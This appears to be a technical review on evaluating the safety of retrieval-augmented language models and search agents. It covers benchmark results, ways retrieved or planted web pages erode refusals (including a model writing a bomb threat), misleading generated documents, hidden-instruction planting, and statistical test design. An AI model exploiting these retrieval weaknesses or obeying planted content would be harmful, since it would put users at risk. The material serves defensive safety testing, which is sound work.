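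So a document did not rank at the top just because it was generated. The generated documents that ranked highest addressed the question directly, which few web pages do, and they were also among the most misleading in the tests by Amirshahi and colleagues. Planting them can exaggerate both exposure and susceptibility, while planting reworded pages can understate both.

A tester can reduce the problem by having the same model reword the harmless pages too, so that style no longer distinguishes them from the harmful ones. Including some real harmful pages and comparing their ranks with those of the generated ones also helps.

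### Labeling documents automatically

Real collections are too large for people to read, so testers use safety classifiers to find hazardous documents. In HarmURLBench, the set that Nawal and colleagues collected, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 39.4% of the directly enabling pages, and it also flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the request. A tester who deleted every flagged page would therefore keep most of the enabling pages and lose almost a fifth of the opposing ones.

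Of the 382 pages it flagged, only 124 directly enabled the request. The most common label at every grade was intellectual property, since some requests are for copyrighted text. Part of the 39.4% therefore reflects copyright rather than danger. A flag on an opposing page can be correct, because the researchers' human annotators found that some pages with warnings still contained usable detail.

The rate varies even within the paper. In a later experiment on a slightly smaller set, the same classifier flagged 37.0% of opposing pages and 53.7% of enabling ones when it judged the pages alone. Nawal and colleagues don't explain the difference. Testers should at least record the exact prompt and how they cut long pages, since either could change the result.

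Classifiers that flag similar numbers of answers can still have disagreements like the one over cyberattacks in RAG-Safety-Bench. Indira Saravanan and Fraser's three judges each flagged between 14.1% and 19.6% of the answers, but agreement between pairs of judges was only 0.47 to 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

People should therefore read a sample of the unflagged documents as well as the flagged ones. If someone reads 200 randomly chosen unflagged sets of documents and finds nothing hazardous, up to about 1.5% of the unflagged sets could still be hazardous. If the measured exposure rate were 5.3%, the true rate could then be as high as 6.7%.

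### Storing and sharing hazardous text

Other researchers can't check a test without its documents, but publishing them may help people who want to do harm. The main ways of sharing the documents compare as follows.

| Method | Can others repeat the test? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with gated access | Yes, if they get approval | An approved user could pass the files on |
| Links without copies | Only while the pages stay online and unchanged | The list itself leads people to hazardous pages |
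| Sanitized substitutes | Yes | Models may react differently to them |
| Excerpts from public sources | Yes | They put scattered information in one place |

Nawal and colleagues chose gated access for HarmURLBench because they feared that openly releasing the addresses, stored pages or harmful search queries would make it easy to collect the material again. To get the addresses, labels and stored pages, researchers must identify themselves and agree to use the data only for research, not to redistribute it, and to honor takedown requests from page owners. The documentation and scoring rules are public. The original publishers keep the rights to the text.

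By the same reasoning, publishing only links to hazardous pages would be a poor compromise, because anyone can follow the links while the pages are still online. Links do avoid copying other people's text, and a page disappears from the test when its owner deletes it.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser put RAG-Safety-Bench online for anyone doing research. They argue that because its content comes from Wikipedia, it adds no new knowledge and doesn't make dangerous information meaningfully easier to get. They admit that the benchmark brings this information together, but think the benefit to safety research outweighs the risk. Wikipedia's license allows redistribution if they credit the articles, describe their changes and use the same license.

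Every page in HarmURLBench was public too, so the two teams disagree about how much harm comes from gathering public text in one place. Both choices may be reasonable, since anyone can search Wikipedia and its editors remove some dangerous material, while HarmURLBench is the product of repeated searches and its labels identify the pages most useful to a malicious user. The case for open release is weaker for the parts of RAG-Safety-Bench that match harmful questions with the exact passages that answer them, because those also save such a user some work.

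False medical documents pose a different risk, since they can mislead people who come across them by accident. Bigdeli and colleagues made their data public anyway, along with their prompts and code. If such documents spread to ordinary websites, search engines could return them and future models could train on them. Clear labels inside each file would warn people but would also reveal the test to the model, so the tester would have to remove the labels before running it.

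Sanitized text is the safest to share, but it can change the result. Nawal and colleagues' masking experiment covered 50 requests for which an opposing page had made Qwen-2.5-7B more compliant. The model's estimated probability of starting with a refusal was 83% without a page, 18% with the original page and 65% after GPT-4o replaced the words specific to the harmful subject. A test with the sanitized pages would have missed most of the drop in refusals. For tests of misinformation, a false claim about an invented drug is a safer substitute, though no real sources will contradict it.

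Testers also have to secure the models' answers. The harmful details often come from the model rather than the page, so a test's logs may be more dangerous than its documents. The people who check the material need protection too. HarmURLBench's annotators knew the risks beforehand and could stop at any time.

A provider's terms of service can limit testing even when the documents are safe to share. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models for this reason, fearing that providers would ban them, although Claude, a commercial model, had written their harmful questions. They ask researchers with internal access to commercial models to run the benchmark and publish the results. Nawal and colleagues did test commercial models, but if many academics are more cautious, published results will mostly cover small open models, while many of the products people use run on much larger ones.

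## Comparisons between Wikipedia, the open web and selected pages

Someone choosing between an encyclopedia and live search would like to know how far the choice alone changes a model's behavior. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, come close to a direct test. They gave five models the same questions without documents, with Wikipedia and with the open web. (This is a different team from Yu, Kim and Kim, who studied AI-written pages in search results.)

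### No documents, Wikipedia and the web

Four of the models are open and have 3 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The fifth is GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model. The researchers built a Wikipedia agent and a web agent with the software framework Agno, and a second web agent with another framework, AutoGen. Both web agents searched with DuckDuckGo.

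The harmful requests came from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena, which has 250 tasks involving harm such as harassment and cybercrime. The questions that invite stereotypes came from BBQ and AIR-Bench. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model classed as refusals, averaged over the five models.

| Question set | No documents | Wikipedia (Agno) | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) |
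|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 80% | 78% | 83% |
| SafeArena | 84% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| BBQ | 90% | 70% | 63% | 65% |
| AIR-Bench | 75% | 53% | 52% | 50% |

Adding Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate by 17 to 22 percentage points. Replacing Wikipedia with the whole web changed the rate by about 3 points or less on the harmful requests, and the rate rose for AutoGen on XSTest. The margins of error for single agents are mostly between 5 and 12 points, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Only BBQ shows a sizable further drop.

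The abstract of the conference version, *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, describes a consistent decline in safety as models gain broader access to external sources. The results support this for the change from no documents to Wikipedia, but for harmful requests they show little sign of a further decline from Wikipedia to the web.

The small decline on XSTest came from one model, Qwen. With the Agno agents, Qwen refused 68% of the requests when it had Wikipedia and 55% when it had the web, while the average for the other four models rose slightly. With AutoGen and the same web search engine, Qwen refused 82%. This 27-point difference between agent frameworks is larger than the average effect of adding Wikipedia.

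Other parts of the pipeline also mattered more than the collection. When Yu and colleagues added an instruction to consider ethical problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards, the agents' average refusal rates on the harmful requests rose by between 4 and 15 points, though never back to the level without documents. In another of their experiments, Llama with an embedding-based retriever for Wikipedia refused 68% of the XSTest requests and 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 86% and 65% for the ordinary Wikipedia agent. Comparing one team's Wikipedia score with another team's web score would therefore reveal very little about the collections.

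A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous answers. The judge also graded safety from 1 to 5. On XSTest, the models averaged 4.91 without documents and scored slightly lower with Wikipedia (4.53) than with the two web agents (4.58 and 4.61). Part of the drop from 4.91 may come from answers that were less sensitive but not dangerous, since an answer with no harmful content could get a 4 if it showed little sensitivity. The decline is clearer on SafeArena, from 4.54 without documents to 3.96 with Wikipedia and 3.81 with either web agent.

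The paper also states that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without it, which are copies of the open models modified to remove their tendency to refuse. Several of the bias results support this. On XSTest and SafeArena, however, where the uncensored copies had average refusal rates of 52% and 35%, all the agents in the main comparison refused at least as often as the uncensored copy of the same model. Only Llama with the embedding-based retriever, in the separate experiment, refused less often than its uncensored copy.

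Refusal rates fell less in larger models when they gained access to Wikipedia. Gemma's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 99% to 68% in the 1-billion-parameter version, but only from 100% to 94% in the 27-billion-parameter version. On SafeArena, it fell by 58 percentage points in the smaller version and 21 in the larger one.

The web may have added so little because an agent reads only what the search engine ranks near the top, or because small models supply the harmful part from memory regardless of the source. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the retrieved pages were relevant or hazardous, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

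### Pages sorted by relevance and stance

In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, AgentReveal, the user gives the model the address of a page, and no search takes place. The researchers decide what is on the page, which comes from HarmURLBench, their graded set of stored web pages.

GPT-4 had to give a page at least 3 out of 5 for relevance, which means that the page discusses something related to the request but not necessarily as its main subject. GPT-4 rated stance by treating the page as if it were a model's answer to the request, giving a 1 to a page that steers the reader away from the request and a 5 to one that provides everything the user asked for.

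The researchers searched only for helpful material, but the results still included warnings and counterarguments. An agent that searches for harmful material is therefore likely to find such pages too. Two people rescored 300 of the pages and mostly agreed with GPT-4. Where their scores differed from GPT-4's, the difference was usually a single grade, often on pages that contained both warnings and usable detail.

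The next table gives the eight open models' average scores with the middle grades of stance included. A score of 1 is a full refusal and 5 is full compliance.

| What the model read | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the request | 2.25 |
| One that discusses the subject without providing what the user asked for | 2.73 |
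| One that provides part of it | 2.71 |
| One that provides most of it | 2.71 |
| One that provides all of it | 2.91 |

A page that only discusses the subject caused more than four-fifths of the increase that a fully enabling page did. Removing every page with harmful instructions from a collection would therefore leave most of the effect in place. The share of answers that scored 3 or more also rose, from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with a relevant one.

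The pages on unrelated subjects still covered dangerous topics (malware for cash machines, an illegal drug and a security flaw in Linux), and some contained instructions. On average, they did not make answers to other harmful requests more harmful, which suggests that a page's danger depends on how well it matches the request. But there were only 15 of these pages, and their effect varied by model. Scores rose by 0.2 to 0.3 for two of the Qwen models and fell from 2.02 to 1.36 for Gemma-3-12B.

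The increase also varied by subject. With relevant pages, harmfulness rose by 1.50 for cybercrime but by only 0.40 for harassment. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the models already scored 3.14 without any page, so retrieval could add little.

In one case, Qwen-2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when it was given no page. After reading an emergency plan about evacuating a building, it wrote the threat and added that making such threats is illegal. The researchers examined 54 cases in which an opposing page had made one of two Qwen models more harmful. About 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page, which fits their explanation that the harmful part came from the model's memory.

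Shortened pages still made the models more harmful. In six of the models, whole pages raised harmfulness by 0.92 over the baseline, summaries of up to 400 words by 0.58, and the five passages that BM25 ranked highest for the request by 0.88. BM25 selects the passages that best match the harmful request, so splitting documents into chunks, as most RAG systems do, offers little protection.

Comparing pages by stance is less well controlled than comparing relevant pages with unrelated ones, because an opposing page and an enabling page may also differ in length, source and vocabulary.

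### Fetching and answering in one turn

In the main condition, the user sent the page's address and the harmful request in one message. The answers were less harmful when the model fetched the page first and received the request in a second message (2.44 on average instead of 2.66).

Nawal and colleagues call the difference commitment bias. A model that fetches a page for a harmful request has already begun to carry out the request, and they think this makes it less likely to refuse afterwards. They tested other explanations with six models and fully enabling pages.

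| Order of the conversation | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Address and harmful request together | 2.95 |
| A harmless greeting, then address and request together | 2.85 |
| Page first, then the request | 2.66 |
| Page, one harmless question, then the request | 2.55 |
| Page, two harmless questions, then the request | 2.53 |

The greeting produced only about a third of the improvement that the second message did, so the second message didn't help only by giving the model another chance to refuse. The model's attention to the page also didn't decline steadily, since the second harmless question changed almost nothing.

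The instructions probably strengthen the effect, because they tell the model to fetch the page before it responds, and a model that follows them cannot refuse first. When the researchers gave models a request without an address and made fetching optional, the models tried to fetch something for between 1.4% (o4-mini) and 85.1% (Qwen-2.5-3B) of harmful requests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B also need caution, because 47% of its answers in the one-message condition were further tool calls instead of text.

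Separating the messages didn't make the models less useful. On 94 harmless quiz questions, seven models averaged 85% correct when they fetched the page before answering and 69% when they did both at once. The order of messages is one more setting to keep fixed when comparing collections in a safety test.

### Smaller effects in commercial models

The same experiments on six larger models gave mostly weaker results. In the table, a positive number means the answers became more harmful on the five-point scale. The pages in both columns oppose the request.

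| Model | Opposing page instead of no page | One message instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight open models (second column covers all stances) | +0.45 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5 in the first column, 3.7 in the second) | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 | +0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 | −0.37 |

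Without a page, Claude refused every request and o4-mini refused nearly all of them. In the first column, only the two Gemini models came near the average for the open models. DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when it fetched the page first, so separating the steps does not always help.

The first column leaves out copyright for these six models but not for the open ones. The researchers explain that an opposing page about copyright usually discusses enforcement rather than the work the user wants, so it doesn't match the request. That is a fair reason to report copyright separately, but leaving it out makes a large difference. With an opposing page, the harmfulness of answers to copyright requests fell by 3.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and by about 1.8 for Claude and DeepSeek-V3. If all five categories counted equally, the overall effect would be negative for all three models.

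### Does it matter what the documents contain?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the decline in safety depends little on the retrieved text. AgentReveal suggests that whether safety declines at all depends on the text's relevance. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that safety declined with on-topic articles in only some models.

Yu and colleagues base their claim on an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B and Wikipedia. A single document from one search lowered the refusal rate, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each lowered it only slightly more. The team then improved the search, raising the share of needed articles found among the top five results from 16.8% to 49.7%. The model became no less safe, and on some measures it was slightly safer.

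These results show that the number of documents and the accuracy of the search made little difference to this model. They don't show that the documents' content doesn't matter, because the researchers never replaced relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The researchers also measured search accuracy on HoVer, a set of factual claims to verify. A search that is better at finding evidence for such claims may be no better at finding pages close to a harmful request.

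AgentReveal is better evidence on this point because the model, the request and the instructions stayed the same while the page's relevance changed. The average dropped from 2.66 to 1.72. Content can also have the opposite effect. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes models that refuse harmless questions because of harmful text among the retrieved documents. The claim by Yu and colleagues is therefore too broad.

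It is harder to explain why on-topic documents had such a large effect in AgentReveal and such a small one in RAG-Safety-Bench. The choice of models explains some of the difference. Four of the eight models in AgentReveal are versions of Qwen, the family that also did worst with on-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench. Opposing pages raised harmfulness by 0.70 on average for the Qwen models and by 0.20 for the others.

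Pages that discuss the subject without providing what the user asked for are more like Wikipedia articles than opposing pages are, since Wikipedia articles usually describe a subject without arguing for or against anything. These pages raised harmfulness by 1.30 for the Qwen models and 0.58 for the others. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B both got worse by about 0.4 with them, although neither got clearly worse with on-topic articles in RAG-Safety-Bench, so something besides the choice of models must contribute to the difference.

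Different instructions are a likely reason why harmful answers almost disappeared with random documents in RAG-Safety-Bench, whereas unrelated pages in AgentReveal left the average close to the baseline. In RAG-Safety-Bench, the model has to answer only from the documents, while AgentReveal asks it to respond "based on the content", which leaves more room for its own knowledge. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested the stricter instruction by giving a model three accurate passages on other subjects. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, including on questions it could answer without any passages.

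*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) provides related evidence from newer models. It scores how closely harmful answers stick to the text that the user supplied. When models could use their own knowledge as well as that text, rather than the text alone, the score fell from 4.99 to 3.62 for GPT-5.2 and from 4.90 to 3.71 for Gemini 3 Pro. If on-topic documents cause harm by prompting a model to recall harmful details, an instruction that discourages recall should reduce the harm. Such instructions don't always work, since An and colleagues saw models add details from memory despite a similar one.

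Scoring probably contributes as well. When asked how to intercept network traffic, Phi-4 replied that this was illegal and then explained how to protect a network. Indira Saravanan and Fraser give this as an example of a response that is neither a refusal nor flagged as harmful. On AgentReveal's five-point scale, it would probably score 2, because it offers a warning and general information. If a model moved from flat refusals to answers like this, its refusal rate would fall and its average harmfulness would rise, but its share of unsafe answers would stay the same. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answers that scored 3 or more in AgentReveal also rose sharply.

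The teams also define a safe page differently. An and colleagues counted any document that their judges did not flag as containing a harmful answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed on-topic articles that contained any part of the expected answer. An opposing page in AgentReveal only has to argue against the request, and it may still describe the harmful method to warn about it. When the AgentReveal researchers scored the opposing pages in their 54 Qwen cases as if they were answers, the averages were 1.93 and 2.35, well above the score for a full refusal. Some of these pages may have given the model more usable information than the label "opposing" suggests.

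The articles in RAG-Safety-Bench may also be less relevant to the requests. For a question about a bomb that can defeat armored vehicles, one of the on-topic articles is about blast walls. HarmURLBench's pages came from repeated searches for each request, although its minimum for relevance is not strict either. Running the HarmURLBench pages with the instructions and judges from RAG-Safety-Bench would show how much each difference matters.

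### Safety training on an old copy of Wikipedia

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem through training. Their agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with BM25 up to three times per question and received three documents per search. (Dong and colleagues' test with planted pages is also called *SafeSearch*.)

On 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 14.3% without documents and 51.0% when software always added them. As a search agent that could choose whether to search, it gave harmful answers to 27.3%. Training it only on answering factual questions raised the rate to 36.3%. When the training also rewarded safe answers and safe search queries, the rate fell to 0.2%, and the agent stayed just as accurate on factual questions. For a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B, the rate fell from 63.5% to 15.0%.

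The safety training may not have taught the agent to handle dangerous documents, since the agent mostly stopped retrieving them. After training, the 7B agent ran searches for only 4.9% of these requests, down from 68.6%. The same judge model supplied the safety rewards and measured the results, so the agent may have learned some of that judge's preferences. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the method works on the open web, where they expect more hazardous text that is harder to filter.

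They also tested a filter that removed unsafe documents from the search results of the agent without safety training. It lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 36.3% to 35.2%. The remaining documents were still results for the agent's own queries, so the small drop doesn't show that content is irrelevant. AgentReveal would lead us to expect the same outcome, since relevant pages can cause most of the harm even when they don't provide what the user asked for.

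### Newer models

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a follow-up to AgentReveal, provides some of the evidence on newer commercial models. It used 296 of the fully enabling pages and let each model decide whether to fetch them. The table shows the results for requests in English, and its last column is the product of the other two.

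| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2% | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.7% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5% | 73.5% | 29.0% |

Haiku looks about twice as dangerous as Sonnet when the two are judged only by what they did after reading a page. Overall they are almost equal, because Haiku declined to fetch most of the pages. Haiku probably fetched pages mainly for the requests it found least objectionable, so its 44.4% figure doesn't predict what it would do if a pipeline gave it every page. The study compares languages, not collections, so these figures don't show how much the pages added to what the models would have answered without them.

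The researchers also translated the pages, which changes the documents but keeps their content. This did not make harmful answers consistently more common, and for the four commercial models, the average rate of harmful answers after fetching fell by 3.1 points. Translating the request had a much larger effect. The share of requests that led these models to fetch the page and give a harmful answer rose from 17.7% in English to between 28.2% and 55.3% in six other languages. A test with a multilingual collection but only English questions would miss this increase.

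Whether a model fetches a page also depends on the user's purpose. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) rewords the request while keeping the address of a page on a harmful subject the same. Replacing the harmful action with a neutral one changed how often models fetched the page by 19 points on average, and by 23 to 51 points for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the user had a protective or educational purpose, six of the seven models fetched the page almost every time. Models' exposure to the same collection can therefore be much higher for harmless questions about a dangerous subject than for openly harmful ones.

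Models that search the open web themselves retrieve different collections of documents. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of answer quality, compares the sources that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 retrieve. Claude used the largest number of different websites, while GPT-5.4 relied on the most concentrated set. If one model gave safer answers than another in a live test, the reason could be its training or the pages it retrieved. A tester could separate these two effects by saving the pages that each model retrieved and giving them to the others.

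## Matching the collection to the purpose of the test

A collection that works well for comparing two models can be useless for predicting how often users will get a dangerous answer. Testers should therefore decide how they will use the result before they choose the documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives the same advice about AI tests generally in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

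| Purpose | Suitable collection | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Curated, with the same documents for every model; also a frozen collection if the models do their own searching | How often users would meet such documents, or which model is safer at another exposure rate |
| Checking a change before release | A frozen copy of what the product searches, with the same index and retriever unless they are what changed | Failures caused by newer documents |
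| Estimating harm in use | The product's real sources, searched with real users' questions | Very rare failures, or the failure rate after the sources change |
| Finding new failures | Live search, plus planted pages | How common the failures are, or that no others exist |
| Testing a filter | Known hazardous documents mixed with similar harmless ones, then a realistic collection | Protection against hazards unlike those in the test |

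Someone choosing a model should give every candidate the same search tool, because otherwise differences between the tools may determine the result. If the choice is between finished products, each should use its own tool, since customers will get that tool too. In both cases, the same judge should score all the answers by the same criteria.

Fixed tests are good at catching failures that testers have already thought of. In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends red teaming, which means probing a system for weaknesses, to find other failures. When live search turns up a new failure, the tester should save the pages at once and add them to the curated collection.

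Testing a filter requires a realistic collection as well as a curated one because the proportion of hazardous pages affects how well the filter appears to perform. Dong and colleagues tested a filter that caught 44.2% of the planted pages. Suppose, for illustration, that it also removed 5% of harmless pages. If half the pages in a test were hazardous, about 90% of the pages it removed would be hazardous, compared with less than 1% if one page in a thousand were hazardous.

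Dong and colleagues also found that the filter mostly succeeded because the planted pages' unreliability was barely disguised. A developer who tunes a filter on such pages should test it on different pages, preferably from another source. NAAIMES calls reporting results on the data used for tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing what models can do.

### A two-part design

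If hazardous documents are rare, a test with ordinary questions will produce very few cases in which one reaches the model. A tester can instead measure susceptibility on a curated collection, where every case includes a hazardous document, and measure the exposure rate on a realistic one. The formula for combining exposure and susceptibility then gives an estimate of the overall unsafe rate.

The estimate also needs the unsafe rate for questions that retrieve nothing hazardous, measured on the realistic collection. Without it, the estimate can be far too low. For Llama-3-8B in the Wikipedia experiment by An and colleagues, multiplying exposure by susceptibility gives 1.7%, but the measured unsafe rate was 9.2%.

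In the curated part, the hazardous document should appear among ordinary search results, as it would in the product. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested five models on harmless questions. The models answered 82% to 92% correctly when they received the right document, but only 20% to 33% when the input included distractors and a limited amount of the evidence. If harmful answers are similarly hard to pick out, a test that supplies the hazardous document alone will overstate susceptibility.

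For the realistic part, the tester runs real users' questions through the retriever, labels the documents it returns, and has the model answer. Finally, the tester runs new questions through the complete pipeline, with all filters on, to check the estimate. IMDA also recommends testing an application's components as well as its output. An application can answer correctly even after retrieving irrelevant documents, so testing only the output can miss a fault.

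The combination fails if exposure and susceptibility are both high for the same subjects. Suppose half of users' questions are about malware, with an exposure rate of 10% and a susceptibility of 50%. The other half are about other subjects, with rates of 0.6% and 13%. The averages are 5.3% and 31.5%, as for Llama-3-8B, and their product is again 1.7%. But hazardous documents would actually lead to unsafe answers for about 2.5% of all questions. The remedy is to calculate each subject separately:

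$$U=\sum_c w_c\left[(1-h_c)\,s_{\text{safe},c}+h_c\,s_{\text{haz},c}\right]$$

Here $w_c$ is the share of real questions about subject $c$, and the other symbols are the exposure rate and the two unsafe rates for that subject.

Separating subjects doesn't help if the curated documents are much more persuasive than real ones, or if testers kept only the cases that had already misled some model. It also doesn't help if a search often returns several hazardous documents and each curated case contains only one. Search agents choose their own searches, so testers need a separate exposure rate for each agent.

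An end-to-end run may not reveal these errors. At an exposure rate of 0.1%, a run with 2,000 questions will include about two exposed questions, so susceptibility could be 10% or 90% with almost no effect on the total. A tester should therefore also compare the answers to naturally exposed questions with the curated results, although there may be too few for a close comparison.

### How many questions to ask

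To estimate an unsafe rate of about $p$ to within a margin $m$ at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent cases. For a rate of 30% and a margin of five percentage points, this gives 323. In a curated collection, all 323 can be exposed. With ordinary questions and an exposure rate of 5.3%, the tester would need about 6,100 questions to get as many exposed cases.

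SafeSearch has 300 cases and the balanced version of RAG-Safety-Bench has 346 questions, so both are about the right size for a single overall rate but too small for detailed results by subject. With 20 questions in a category and an unsafe rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow subject and 100 to 200 for a wider one. At the same unsafe rate, the margin is 13 points with 50 prompts and six with 200.

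Asking the same question again adds less information than asking a new one. If each of a set of cases has $k$ answers, and the correlation between answers to the same case is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, SafeSearch's three runs of 300 cases would be worth about 346.

Comparing two models usually takes more cases than estimating one model's unsafe rate. Suppose one model's true unsafe rate is 30% and another's is 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 1,250 separate cases per model. Giving both models the same cases reduces this number. If one model fails and the other doesn't in 15% of the cases, about 470 cases are enough.

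A tester may first want to know whether exposure occurs at all. The number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one exposure is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-h)}.$$

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one exposure, a test needs about 55 questions if the exposure rate is 5.3% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. IMDA's guide estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. By the same formula, it takes about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure.

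If exposure is rare, an error in measuring susceptibility has little effect on the overall estimate. With Llama-3-8B's figures, a five-point error in susceptibility changes the estimated unsafe rate by less than 0.3 points, whereas a three-point error in the rate for safe documents changes it by 2.8 points. A tester who wants the overall rate should therefore use most of the test budget on ordinary questions.

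The two-part design also makes the overall rate only slightly more precise. With 323 curated cases and 1,900 ordinary questions, the margin for Llama-3-8B would be about 1.2 points, compared with 1.3 from counting the unsafe answers to the same 1,900 questions. The design is worth using when a tester needs to know why answers are unsafe, how a filter would change the rate, or what would happen if hazardous documents became more common.

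All these margins describe chance variation in the choice of cases, not how the test differs from real use. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A model-written collection may represent little more than what that model tends to write. Generating thousands more cases would then narrow the margin without making the result more relevant to users.

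### Example: a hospital assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers questions from hospital staff by searching the hospital's own guidelines and, when they don't cover a question, the web. The main dangers are a web page with false medical advice and a withdrawn guideline that is still in the document store. For instance, the hospital may have lowered the maximum dose of a drug without deleting the old instructions.

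The hospital can audit its guidelines and correct them, but it can't do the same for the web. The two sources therefore need separate exposure rates and separate curated cases. Four collections would cover most of what the hospital needs to know:

| Collection | Contents | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Curated cases | 323 withdrawn or altered guidelines and 323 false web pages, each among ordinary results | Before every release, with new failures added as they turn up |
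| Copy of the guidelines | All current and withdrawn versions, copied together with their access rights | Before every release, with a fresh copy each month and after any major revision |
| Saved web results | The pages returned for 2,000 questions from staff, with dates | Before every release, with fresh searches every three months |
| Live web | Results for 300 of those questions | Every month, and after an important drug warning |

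If 1% of questions return a false web page, the 300 live questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such page. The schedule fits IMDA's advice to repeat the same tests after a significant change to an application and to run smaller checks in between. It also recommends more frequent reviews where up-to-date information is critical to safety, and gives clinical guidance as an example.

Each curated case needs controls. Replacing the withdrawn guideline with the current one shows whether the assistant can answer correctly when its documents are right. The hospital also needs a baseline run without retrieval and a run with harmless documents on the same subject. It should also remove a guideline without replacing it and check whether the assistant says it has no answer. *Know Or Not* (2025) describes a software library for building tests of this kind from an organization's own documents.

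Suppose that, among the 2,000 staff questions, 40 retrieve a withdrawn guideline, 20 retrieve a false web page, and none retrieve both. In the curated cases, the assistant gives unsafe answers to 20% of those with a withdrawn guideline and 50% of those with a false page. Among the 1,940 unexposed questions, 1% get an unsafe answer. The expected number of unsafe answers is then

$$1940\times 0.01+40\times 0.20+20\times 0.50\approx 37,$$

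or about 1.9% of all questions. False web pages would cause slightly more of them than withdrawn guidelines, although staff would encounter them half as often. About half the unsafe answers would occur without any hazardous document, so cleaning up the sources would not be enough.

The hospital then puts 2,000 new questions through the complete assistant. Allowing for chance in both the estimate and the new run, about 22 to 53 unsafe answers would be consistent with the estimate. If there were 80, the hospital should look for something the curated cases did not cover, such as pages more persuasive than those in the test. The new run would also produce about 60 naturally exposed questions, which could help identify the cause.

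The hospital should decide before testing what results it will accept. IMDA recommends zero tolerance in the test for known failures that could cause severe or irreversible harm, which here would include potentially fatal doses. But even a system that passes all 323 cases could still fail on up to about 0.9% of similar ones. An average score would be a poor basis for approval because a fatal dose would count the same as a minor error.

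What counts as unsafe also depends on who is asking. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that an intelligence officer, an ordinary adult and a schoolchild should not all get the same dangerous information. In the hospital, a pharmacist may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, but the same answer could be dangerous on a screen in the waiting room. The judge's instructions should therefore specify the intended users. A separate test, with several user accounts and invented patient records, would check access rights.

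Staff ratings are unlikely to replace these tests once the assistant is in use. In SafeSearch, a judge model scored how helpful answers appeared, from 0 to 100. With tool calling, the average score was 91.4 with ordinary search results and 92.2 when a bad page was among them. An unsafe answer can seem as useful as a safe one, so the hospital needs people with medical knowledge to check a sample of answers against current guidelines.

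### What a test report should state

Official guidance on testing AI has expanded in 2026, but little of it is specifically about the safety of RAG systems. NAAIMES mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and leaves out tests of refusals, agents, and how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. IMDA's guide is more relevant because it explains how to test retrieval, though mainly as a source of inaccurate answers, and recommends planting documents with hidden instructions in the sources an application reads.

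According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in January 2026, consistent practices for making tests valid, transparent and reproducible are only beginning to emerge. In August, NIST published a draft framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems. It describes a four-stage method that lets organizations build tests around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.)

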